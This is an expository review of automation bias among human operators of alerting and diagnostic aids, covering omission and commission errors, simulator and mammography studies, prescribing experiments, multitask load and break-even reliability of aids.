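# Automation bias at anomaly-monitoring consoles: how often operators follow wrong advice and abandon correct judgements

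## What a console operator decides, and what counts as an automation error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the idea its usual definition in 1996, in work on automated cockpits, and researchers have since looked for it among pilots, radiologists, people writing prescriptions and students at simulated control panels. The concern is with advisory automation, which is software that raises alerts, diagnoses faults or recommends actions while a person makes the decision. Such software ("the aid") usually helps. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note in *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on health care, that most research finds clinical decision support improves overall performance, but that the new errors it can introduce often go unrecognised.

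An operator might, for example, look after a cooling circuit in a plant. A pump moves water from a tank through a filter to the machinery. Four gauges show the tank level, the pressure ahead of the filter, the flow beyond it and the water temperature. An automated aid reads the same instruments. When the readings look abnormal, it sounds an alert, names a fault and recommends a repair, which the operator accepts or rejects. The gauges stay on the screen the whole time.

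The two most important faults are a leak and a blocked filter. A leak lowers the tank level and the pressure, and the repair starts with closing a valve to isolate the circuit. A blocked filter does not change the tank level, but it raises the pressure ahead of the filter and reduces the flow, and the repair is to switch to a spare filter. The temperature rises in both cases, so an operator cannot tell the faults apart from the temperature gauge alone.

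### Alerts, recommendations and the errors they invite

For most of a shift, the operator decides whether anything needs attention. When something does, the operator decides what is wrong and what to do about it. The aid's alerts help with noticing a problem, and its diagnoses and recommendations help with identifying it and choosing a response, but either kind of help can fail without the other.

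An omission error occurs when an operator misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a slow leak might start without the aid raising an alert. The level gauge visibly drifts down for twenty minutes, but the operator doesn't notice because they have come to treat the lack of an alert as an all-clear.

Suppose the filter clogs, but the aid reports a leak and recommends closing the isolating valve. The level is steady and the pressure is high, which together are evidence against a leak. An operator who closes the valve anyway makes a commission error, which means following the aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. Closing the valve also cuts off the remaining cooling.

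Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, link commission and omission errors to the distinction between compliance and reliance that the human-factors researcher Meyer drew in 2004. Compliance means acting because the aid gives a warning, while reliance means not acting because the aid indicates that all is well. Undue compliance leads to commission errors, and undue reliance leads to omission errors.

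The match between function and error is not perfect, because an alert can also be false. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, describes an aid that sometimes announced that a gauge had entered its red zone when it had not. A participant who pressed the button for that gauge made a commission error, even though the alert had failed. Wrong diagnoses also blur the distinction, because the operator who isolates the circuit to stop an imaginary leak leaves the filter blocked. This counts as a commission error, since the operator knew that something was wrong and acted on bad advice about what it was.

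### The behaviour and its outcome

Automation bias is a way of working in which an operator uses an aid's output in place of the raw readings, and it only occasionally leads to errors. For example, an operator who accepts a correct diagnosis of a leak without looking at the level gauge is working this way but makes no error. Verification, which means checking the aid's output against the raw readings before acting, makes a visible difference only when the aid fails. Experimenters therefore deliberately make the aid fail on some trials, and much of the evidence comes from what people did on a handful of trials in a long session.

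Automation complacency, a related fault in monitoring, means checking an automated function less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. An operator who looks at the tank level once an hour is complacent if the aid is known to miss one slow leak in ten and a dry tank would wreck the pump. The same hourly check may be sensible if the aid almost never misses a leak and a fault would do little harm. Judging an operator complacent therefore requires a standard for how much checking is enough, and many studies have none. Alberdi and colleagues report no general agreement on what complacency is or how to measure it. They also cite the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that calling operators complacent blames them for problems that often lie in the tool's design.

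Research groups define automation bias differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. Others, including Skitka, attribute both kinds of error to automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also uses this broader definition. It is more convenient for a console, where the same habit of not checking the gauges can lead to either error.

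Reliability is the share of events on which the aid is right. If the cooling circuit has had 200 faults and the aid flagged and correctly diagnosed 190 of them, its reliability is 95 percent. The figure depends on what one counts. In one of Skitka's experiments, the aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others, so Skitka describes it as 94 percent reliable in giving notice, 94 percent in its instructions and 88 percent across all events. Participants who had worked with the aid underestimated its reliability on both functions, putting it at about 81 percent for notices and 82 percent for instructions.

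The first failure is the first error an operator encounters from an aid that has been right until then. At the console, the aid might diagnose a clogged filter as a leak after three months of correct diagnoses. Wickens and colleagues built their experiment around this event. It is the closest an experiment comes to the experience of using a very reliable aid, but it is hard to study because each participant can supply only one first failure and afterwards knows that the aid can be wrong.

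A reversal happens when someone changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. In clinical papers, the term is "negative consultation". For example, an operator reads the gauges and correctly concludes that the filter is blocked, then sees the aid report a leak and closes the isolating valve. A commission error does not require an earlier correct judgement, and often the operator had formed no view before the advice arrived.

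### What researchers compare

A wrong decision does not prove automation bias. An operator who closes the valve on a blocked filter may have followed the aid, or may have misread the pressure gauge and would have done the same without the aid. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need a baseline to compare the decision with.

One option is to compare aided operators with an unaided control, a group or condition that does the same task without the aid. Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target with a joystick, followed a map and watched four gauges. Half of them had an aid. The aid did not announce six of the events, so both groups had to notice these without a prompt. Aided participants missed an average of 2.44 of the six, and unaided participants missed 0.18. Since the groups differed only in whether they had the aid, we can reasonably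 attribute most of the aided group's misses to its presence.

Skitka did not compare aided and unaided participants on commission errors, reasoning that nobody can follow a wrong instruction without having received one. Participants with the aid made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of six, but that number doesn't measure how much the aid changed what they did. Skitka's argument holds for the definition but is too strict for a task like the cooling circuit, where an unaided operator can also mistake a blocked filter for a leak. A study that records how often this happens has a baseline for the aided errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that included a condition with no decision support. Correct support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6 percent.

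Even a clear difference between aided operators and an unaided control group doesn't show how the aid affected their decisions. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and concluded that readers could do worse with it even on cases where its marks were correct. Dismissing false marks takes time and attention, and a correct mark loses its value in a cluster of obviously false ones. Readers affected in this way are not relying on the aid, and some said they distrusted it.

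Many studies have no unaided group and compare decisions under right advice with decisions under wrong advice. This shows whether people's decisions change with the advice, but not whether wrong advice did any harm. Suppose operators name the fault correctly 95 percent of the time when the aid is right and 60 percent when it is wrong. If operators with no aid manage 60 percent, wrong advice did no harm and the whole gap of 35 points is the benefit of right advice. If they manage 95 percent, the whole gap is harm from wrong advice. The comparison is also harder to interpret when the aid's errors are its own and not planted, because the faults the aid gets wrong may well be ones that people find hard too. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random the faults on which the aid will be wrong, but researchers using records from working consoles cannot.

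The remaining comparison is with the operator's own earlier judgement. The operator records a diagnosis from the gauges, sees the aid's diagnosis, and then decides. Only this design directly records an operator abandoning a correct judgement, and it also records when good advice corrects a wrong one. The mammography software came with a procedure of this kind, under which a reader who had decided to recall a patient before seeing the software's marks was not supposed to drop the recall afterwards. Dropping it was evidence that the reader had given the aid more weight than its designers intended.

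People can change their minds on a second look even without advice, so a strict study needs a control group that looks twice and gets no advice in between. Asking for a judgement first may also alter the behaviour under study. Alberdi and colleagues mention that a designer might require users to record a provisional decision to stop them from cutting their search short. An operator who has already worked through the gauges because the experimenter asked for a judgement is better able to resist bad advice than one who first learns of the fault from the alert.

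All of these designs assume that the researcher knows which source the operator should have believed. This was easy to establish in Skitka's simulated flights, because participants had learned that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Real sensors stick and drift, so an operator may be right to trust a good aid over a doubtful level gauge. Skitka used written scenarios to examine whether automation bias "is in fact, a bias". In one of them, 70 students imagined a damaged aircraft whose computer indicated a fault in one engine while the gauges indicated a fault in the other, and chose which engine to shut down. Each student made 18 such choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. In most choices, students followed the more reliable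 source, although some leaned consistently towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

The result is reassuring about people's reasoning but much less so about their performance at consoles, because the students were shown both readings and both reliabilities. The operator of the cooling circuit has to go and look at the readings, usually without knowing how reliable either source is. Skitka took this difference to mean that people who make commission errors mostly fail to check.

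### Ignoring good alerts

Operators can also make the opposite error and ignore a correct alert. Suppose the aid reports forty leaks in a month and only the last is real. By then the operator has learned to silence the alert and carry on, and does so again while the tank empties. Human-factors researchers call this disuse, as opposed to misuse, which is relying on the aid too much. The everyday name for disuse is crying wolf. Kahn and colleagues include a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system in which a bias against automation caused harm.

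Designing an aid to reduce one of the two failures can increase the other. As Alberdi and colleagues point out, making an aid more sensitive, so that it misses fewer real faults, usually produces more false alerts. The two failures also complicate measurement, because an operator who rejects everything the aid recommends never makes a commission error and would score perfectly in a study that tested only wrong advice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Bias in the Loop* by counting both undercorrection, where people let a wrong suggestion stand, and overcorrection, where they change a correct one.

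### The concern in 2026

Most research on gauges and cockpits predates current AI systems. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat automation bias as a risk that persists with the new tools. They define it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and they cite the older findings from aviation and monitoring tasks for both omission and commission errors. For AI, they cite studies of assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and judge that evidence from generative AI tasks has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025. They add that the size and persistence of the effect appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.

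In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people reviewed suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions taken from tables in company reports. Participants believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them. People accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant extra work, and those with favourable views of AI caught fewer errors. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. The sample is very large for this field, and the results show what makes people more or less willing to accept a wrong suggestion. However, all eight conditions supplied suggestions, so the experiment does not measure how many mistakes the same people would have made on their own.

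Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians became worse at finding tumours without AI some months after they began using it. If the same happens at consoles, the unaided performance that researchers use as a baseline will fall as operators get used to the aid. Long-term studies that could test this are scarce, and researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice.

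## Error rates with and without an aid in simulated monitoring tasks

Besides the omission and commission errors already described, Skitka's gauge experiment recorded how the aided and unaided students did on the events that the aid handled correctly, so we can calculate how much the aid helped as well as how much it harmed performance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) published the experiment as *Does automation bias decision-making?*, which remains a standard reference for the claim that people monitor less well when a computer is monitoring too.

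### The gauge experiment

Each of the 80 students worked alone at a screen divided into four parts. One part held the joystick tracking task, which needed constant attention. In another, a pink square moved across a map, and the student pressed one of two buttons whenever it reached a coloured triangle, as if reporting a position by radio. The third part showed the gauges, whose pointers moved all the time but usually stayed in the normal range. When a pointer entered a red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the button for that gauge before the pointer returned to a safe value by itself. If several pointers entered the red zone together, the student was supposed to press a single reset button instead.

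The fourth part showed the aided half of the students messages that announced events and named the button to press. The experimenter warned these students that the aid, unlike the gauges and the map, could fail.

After two five-minute practice runs, the students completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. The trials contained 100 events: 56 involving a single gauge, 22 involving several gauges and 22 on the map. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to flag six and gave wrong instructions for six. These 12 errors were divided equally among the three types of event.

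Aided students missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, against 3 percent for unaided students, and followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Individual students varied widely. Of the 39 aided students in the analysis, one followed none of the wrong instructions, nine followed one or two, and nine followed all six. The overall tendency also appeared in Skitka's follow-up on crews and instructions, where participants averaged 3.25 commission errors out of six on the same kind of task, compared with 3.92 here.

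The discussion section of the NASA report incorrectly gives aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 percent. The means in the results section imply 59 percent, which matches the 41 percent error rate that Aviation Today quoted from the published paper. The 65 percent may have been confused with the rate at which students followed wrong instructions, which was also 65 percent.

The aid helped on the other 88 events, of which aided students responded correctly to an average of 83.03 and unaided students to 71.85. Over all 100 events, the aided group still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without automation outperformed those with it. This can mislead, because it is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of the session as a whole.

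The aid did not noticeably reduce the students' workload. Skitka found no significant difference in how well students with and without it tracked the target, and both groups reported the same difficulty and effort.

### What the aid added and what it cost

The reported means let us separate the aid's benefit from its harm. Each figure in the table below is an average number of correct responses. The first and last rows give Skitka's totals. The other rows and all the differences are calculated from the reported means.

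| Events | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.2 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.3 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +5.0 |

The totals also allow the comparison of commission errors that Skitka left out. Subtracting the other events from the unaided students' total leaves about six correct responses, a perfect score on the events where the aid gave aided students a wrong instruction. But on some of these events unaided students had nothing to respond to, because the gauge was normal and only the aid reported a red zone.

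Overall, the aid added about 11.2 correct responses on the 88 events it handled well and cost about 6.2 on the 12 it got wrong. That is a gain of 0.127 correct responses for each event handled well and a loss of 0.516 for each failure, so one failure cancelled the benefit of about four successes. If *p* is the share of events on which the aid fails, the average gain per event is

0.127 × (1 − *p*) − 0.516 × *p*

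which falls to zero when *p* is about 0.20. On these figures, an aid that failed on 5 events in 100 would add about 9.5 correct responses, and one that failed on 30 would lose about 6.6. The break-even point also depends on how the aid fails. It would be about 25 percent for an aid whose only failing was silence, and about 16 percent for one whose only failing was wrong instructions.

These break-even points assume that each success and each failure would have the same effect however often the aid failed. That is doubtful, because people who saw an aid fail on every fifth event would probably check it more. Skitka's data on this are hard to interpret. In the table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors of both kinds, but according to the text, those who considered it most reliable made the fewest.

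The scoring adds further uncertainty. Students without the aid failed on 18 percent of the 88 ordinary events but only 3 percent of the six unannounced ones, although the two sets were no different for them. This is partly because any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an unannounced event, whereas ordinary events required a correct response. The mix of events also differed, with single gauges making up more than half of all events but only two of the six unannounced ones. The loss per failure and the gain per success are therefore not on quite the same scale, and 20 percent is only a rough guide to where such an aid stops being worth having.

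A student who pressed exactly the buttons the aid recommended, without ever looking at a gauge, would have scored 88 out of 100. The aided students averaged 88.67, less than one point higher. They dealt correctly with 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures, but their errors on 5 of the 88 events for which the aid had given the right answer nearly cancelled out that gain.

A working console differs from this task in ways that affect error rates both with and without an aid. Events in the task came every 40 seconds on average, which must have helped keep the unaided students alert. The operator of the cooling circuit may wait weeks for a real fault, and without an aid would probably miss more than 3 percent of faults. The aid also failed often, about once every five and a half minutes, and most students kept following it even though they had many chances to discover that the warning about it was true.

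Counting correct responses also treats every error as equally serious. A missed gauge in the simulation reset itself, but wrongly closing the isolating valve once in the cooling circuit could outweigh the benefit of noticing many faults a little sooner. The tolerable rate for such an error could be far below 20 percent.

### Airline pilots in simulators

Students with ten minutes of practice might rely on an aid because they have little skill themselves. Two NASA simulator studies tested airline pilots, who have that skill, but neither provides as good a comparison as the gauge experiment.

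The earlier study, *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991), describes a simulation in which twelve airline crews flew a series of short flights, with four crews using each of three checklists. The first was the ordinary paper list. The second was an electronic list on which the crew confirmed each item by touching the screen. For most items, the third automatically sensed whether the item was complete and, if so, marked it off without the crew's confirmation.

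On the last flight, a fire warning came on for nine seconds shortly after take-off, and another aircraft reported hitting birds. Both engines had lost performance, but the right one was in much worse condition, so shutting down the left engine was a mistake. One of the four crews with the paper checklist made this mistake, as did two of the four with the touch-screen list and three of the four with the automatic one.

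Later accounts, including the one in Aviation Today, report that 25 percent of crews shut down the wrong engine with the paper checklist and 75 percent did with automatic sensing. Those percentages represent one crew out of four and three out of four, so they are much weaker evidence than they sound. If the type of checklist made no difference and four of the eight crews would have shut down the wrong engine anyway, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The expert observer who sat in the cockpit also rated the crews with the automatic checklist highest for communication and decision-making.

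Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, suggest that crews gather less information when they can read the aircraft's state from the checklist instead of its instruments. They saw a similar danger when crews carried out the steps from memory. The first effect is a plausible account of how automation bias might begin, and the paper checklist is a reasonable control. However, a checklist guides crews through a procedure rather than diagnosing a fault, so the study provides little evidence about how often crews follow a wrong diagnosis.

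In the later study, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested about two dozen pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. They planted failures in the automation itself, and the pilots missed about 55 percent of those it did not announce. When the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot shut down the engine.

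According to Aviation Today, the experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators would also reveal a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running, though they had not done so during the flight.

When explaining their decision, 67 percent of the pilots recalled other signs of fire that had not been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots may see what they expect to see. Pilots with such false memories cannot reliably report what they checked, so researchers studying verification have to record the checks as they happen.

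No pilots in the 1998 study flew without the automation. This is a serious gap for the missed failures, because some may have been hard to notice under any conditions, and unaided pilots might also have missed many of the 55 percent. It matters less for the false fire warning, because a pilot with no warning and normal engine readings has no reason to shut the engine down, so the unaided rate would be close to zero. But that result comes from a single event and a type of alert that pilots train to act on quickly, so it may not predict well how the same pilots would treat a routine recommendation.

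### Readers of mammograms

In breast screening, as in console monitoring, a skilled person searches mostly normal material for occasional signs of trouble while software flags possible ones. The images are still and the reader has no second task, but the field has produced an unusually informative comparison of experts working with and without an aid.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how film readers behave when the software misses a cancer. They showed 20 British film readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, with the software's marks. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either placing no marks or marking only the wrong areas.

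All 20 readers had used the software in an earlier trial, in which it missed about three in ten cancers. The researchers chose new cases that resembled the old ones as closely as possible, so that readers would not realise how much worse the software had become. In effect, they tested what happens when an aid people know fairly well gets worse without warning.

The readers recalled only 52 percent of the cancers for further assessment. The researchers had expected a higher figure, and they could not tell whether the software's missing marks had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see. They therefore recruited 19 other readers to assess the same cases without the software. Of the cancers that the software had left unmarked, the unaided readers detected 46 percent and the aided readers 21 percent.

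Aided readers missed 79 percent of the cancers, but the software does not explain all of those misses, because unaided readers missed 54 percent of the same cancers, a difference of 25 percentage points. When the evidence is faint, people miss much of what the aid misses whether they have the aid or not. In the gauge experiment, few of the aided group's misses would have happened without the aid, because anyone who looked at a gauge could see that it was in the red zone.

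The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two conditions in this comparison, because they conceived the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The aided group also had more radiologists (12 of 20 readers, compared with 6 of 19 in the unaided group), but this probably doesn't explain the result, since the aided group did worse. Cancers made up half of the test cases but are rare in ordinary screening, and readers who expect to find many cancers may use the marks differently.

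The earlier trial had a stronger design. Fifty readers each assessed 180 cases twice, with and without the software, in random order and at least a week apart. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* reports no net effect on detection. A later analysis of the same data found that the software helped in some cases and hindered in others, depending on how difficult the case was and how good the reader was at detecting cancers.

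These results are consistent with the arithmetic of the gauge experiment. When the software missed about three cancers in ten, its benefits and harms roughly balanced, and when it missed two in three, readers did worse with it than without it. Because the cases were different, the results don't measure the miss rate at which benefits and harms balance in mammography. They do suggest that an aid with an average effect of zero can still do real harm on the cases where it fails.

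In a more recent experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, presented as coming from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at all experience levels chose the correct grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group chose correctly about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 46 percent.

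These differences are so large that the suggestions almost certainly influenced the radiologists. But nobody graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so it is unknown how much of the gap is harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, appraises nine studies in detail, including a mammography experiment on automation bias. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

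### Trials of current AI aids

Randomised trials of newer medical AI do have unaided controls, and in detection tasks the results mostly favour the aid. Of these tasks, colonoscopy most resembles console monitoring, because the doctor watches live video while the software flags possible growths. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 54.8 percent of patients with the software and 40.4 percent without it. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 percent.

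The largest trial compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two people, in a Swedish screening programme with about 106,000 participants. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so it did not lead to more missed cancers. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

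These trials measure the overall effect of an aid at its natural failure rate, whereas experiments with planted errors measure how people handle the failures. The two kinds of result are compatible because, when failures are rare, the overall effect can be strongly positive even if readers handle each failure badly. Similarly, the aided students scored higher overall while missing 41 percent of the unannounced events. The trial totals do not show how often doctors overlooked a growth because the software had not flagged it. To find that out, researchers would need to identify the software's misses independently and compare how aided and unaided doctors handled them.

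An aid that is more accurate than its users does not always improve their overall performance. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74 percent, a difference well within what chance could produce, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access scored 16 points below their aid, which suggests disuse, whereas the students at the gauges performed about as well as their aid would have done alone. The tasks were very different, though. The gauge aid announced each event and named the button to press, while the physicians had a tool to consult on an open-ended problem.

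## How other tasks, time pressure and a reliable aid change the error rate

All the students in Skitka's gauge experiment, with or without an aid, had to keep a joystick on target for the whole session. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the aided students would still have missed 41 percent of the unannounced events if they'd only had to watch the gauges. Other researchers have varied the number of tasks, the reliability of the aid and the time people have to decide.

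### Monitoring an aid while doing other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the standard experiment on multitask load, or having to do other tasks by hand while supervising the automated one. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, had already described the method and the main results.

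Twenty-four adults used a flight simulation with three windows. In one, they kept a moving target centred with a joystick. In another, they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, while pumps occasionally stopped working. The third showed four temperature and pressure gauges, which an aid monitored for them. When a pointer drifted from its normal position, the aid usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the aid failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice it and press the right key.

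Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes and were told to give them equal attention. The experimenters then told them that the aid would take over the gauges and that they should concentrate on tracking and fuel. They also warned participants that the aid was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. For some participants, the aid caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56 percent). For the others, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters switched the aid off for the last two.

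Participants whose aid had constant reliability detected 33 percent of its failures, while those whose aid varied in reliability detected 82 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in every later one. When the aid stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up. In a second experiment, participants had no tracking or fuel tasks and only had to back up the aid. They caught nearly all of its failures, whether or not its reliability varied.

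The combination of other tasks and the aid seems to have caused the misses. Detection fell to 33 percent only when people had both other work and an aid of constant reliability. During practice, participants detected most gauge faults by hand while also tracking and managing fuel. In the second experiment, people who had the aid but no other work also did well. The instruction to concentrate on tracking and fuel may have contributed, but it can't explain the difference between the groups, because both received it.

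The 1993 study's weak point is its unaided comparison, which was a short practice period rather than a full session without the aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) left the study out of their analysis of aided and unaided performance in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, because it had no sufficiently comparable baseline.

Poor monitoring reduced the share of faults caught most when the aid was consistently mediocre. If a person found only a third of the faults the aid missed, the two together would catch about 71 percent of all faults with an aid that always caught 9 in 16, and about 92 percent with one that always caught 14. The aid with varying reliability caught an average of 11.5, and participants found 82 percent of the remaining 4.5, so together they caught about 95 percent.

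In an experiment in the Navy report, software took over one task at a time for ten minutes. Participants responded faster to gauge faults when it handled the tracking or the fuel management. The benefit faded with practice, so routine manual work may take less attention from experienced operators than from newcomers.

### When the aid fails only once or twice

Even the better aid in these experiments failed twice every ten minutes, far too often for a working console. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a more realistic aid that failed once per session. About half of the participants who were doing other tasks noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it when it came late in the session. By then, participants had seen the aid work correctly for longer but had also spent longer at the screen, so the drop could reflect growing trust, fatigue or both.

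Thackray and Touchstone had earlier looked for a similar effect and found very little. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), they had 40 students watch a simulated radar display for two hours. It showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths. Each aircraft had a label giving its altitude and speed. Half the students had an aid that alerted them when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. The others had to find these pairs by comparing labels.

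The session included 24 such pairs, and the aid failed to announce two of them, one about fifteen minutes after the start and one near the end. It was therefore about 92 percent reliable, slightly more than the better aid in the 1993 experiment. Aided students detected 35 of the 40 pairs that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students), and unaided students detected 36 of the same 40.

The aid slowed students down the first time it failed. All the students in both groups noticed that pair, but the aided students took an average of 28 seconds and the unaided students 14. At the second failure, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that chance could easily explain. All the misses came at the second failure, where 15 of 20 aided students and 16 of 20 unaided students noticed the pair. With groups this small, the aid's true effect could be anything from lowering the miss rate by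 about 20 percentage points to raising it by about 30, so the result is only weak evidence that the aid did no harm.

The students had no competing manual task, which is probably the main reason they did better than the multitasking participants in the 1993 experiment. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other tasks from their own simulation, misses almost disappeared there too.

Other differences between the studies may also have helped. Thackray and Touchstone gave people 90 seconds to notice each event, not ten. With the shorter limit, many of the slow detections at the first failure would have counted as omission errors. Their students also had to look for aircraft whose altitude reading had disappeared. The aid did not announce these, so the students had a reason to keep reading the labels.

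The instructions also differed. Thackray and Touchstone told aided students that backing up the aid was an important part of their task, and they suggest that this may have kept the students attentive. Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to supervise the aid but concentrate on something else. An operator who also has to complete a shift log and answer telephones is probably closer to the second situation, even if the job description stresses monitoring.

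### The effect of a more reliable aid

May and colleagues (1993) and Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), among others, found that people detect a smaller share of an aid's failures when the aid is more reliable. In the 1992 Navy report, by contrast, participants did about equally well with the 56 percent and 87.5 percent reliable aids when reliability was constant. But the 24 participants were split among four versions of the experiment, about six in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

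A better aid can reduce the total number of missed faults even if it makes the operator less watchful. Suppose an aid at the cooling circuit catches 900 of 1,000 faults and the operator notices 60 of the other 100, so 40 go unnoticed. If a new version catches 990 and the operator notices only 2 of the other 10, 8 go unnoticed. The operator's detection rate for faults the aid misses has fallen from 60 to 20 percent, but the plant is safer unless those 8 faults are much more serious than the earlier 40.

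An aid can be so unreliable that people would do better without it. In a 2007 analysis of 16 studies, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon put the dividing line at about 70 percent reliability. Rein and colleagues explain that Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons by whether performance with the aid was significantly better, significantly worse or no different, then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent.

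Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a finer measure, the difference between aided and unaided performance divided by the standard deviation. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they obtained the line

*d* = 7.11 × *R* − 4.64

where *d* is the benefit of the aid and *R* its reliability as a proportion. The benefit is zero when *R* is about 0.65. That is close to the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the results. An aid that is right half the time could fall on either side of the line.

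The estimate also depends heavily on two of the 12 studies. They were the only ones to find any harm from the aid, so without them there would be no dividing line to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks.

In both of those studies, people had several tasks to do. Sorting the 34 comparisons by the number of tasks reveals a pattern that the fitted line hides:

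| Tasks | Comparisons | Better with the aid | No difference | Worse with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task only | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Several tasks | 15 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The counts include small differences that chance could explain. In a single-task visual search experiment, a 67 percent reliable aid greatly improved performance. The multitask results include small losses with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. Certified air traffic controllers did about as well with a 67 percent reliable aid as without one.

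The tasks differ in other ways too, so the table does not prove that multitasking causes the harm. It does suggest that 70 percent is more an average over very different situations than a general property of aids. The gauge experiment, another multitask study, gave the break-even reliability of roughly 80 percent calculated earlier, which is also higher than either estimate.

Applying such a threshold to a console also requires deciding what counts as an event. Rein and colleagues faced this problem with the conflict probe, software that predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other. It passed the 65 percent mark when they counted all the safe encounters it had correctly ignored, but fell short when they counted none of them. If every uneventful minute counts as a correct decision, an aid at the cooling circuit could score 99 percent without raising an alarm all month.

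### Errors in a single task

Film readers in the mammography studies had no other task, yet they missed more cancers when the software had not marked them. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion many human-factors researchers drew from flight simulations, that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, published by David Lyell and colleagues in 2017, reports a clearer test, a prescribing experiment with an unaided control for both omission and commission errors.

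The study had 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia prescribe medicines for nine fictional patients each, working from a short history and a list of requested drugs. One drug on each list was clearly unsafe for the patient. In three cases the system gave no alerts, in another three it correctly flagged the unsafe drug, and in the remaining three it failed to flag the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one instead. The students could consult an on-screen drug reference throughout. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should check every alert.

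| Aid | Students who missed the unsafe drug | Students who rejected the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

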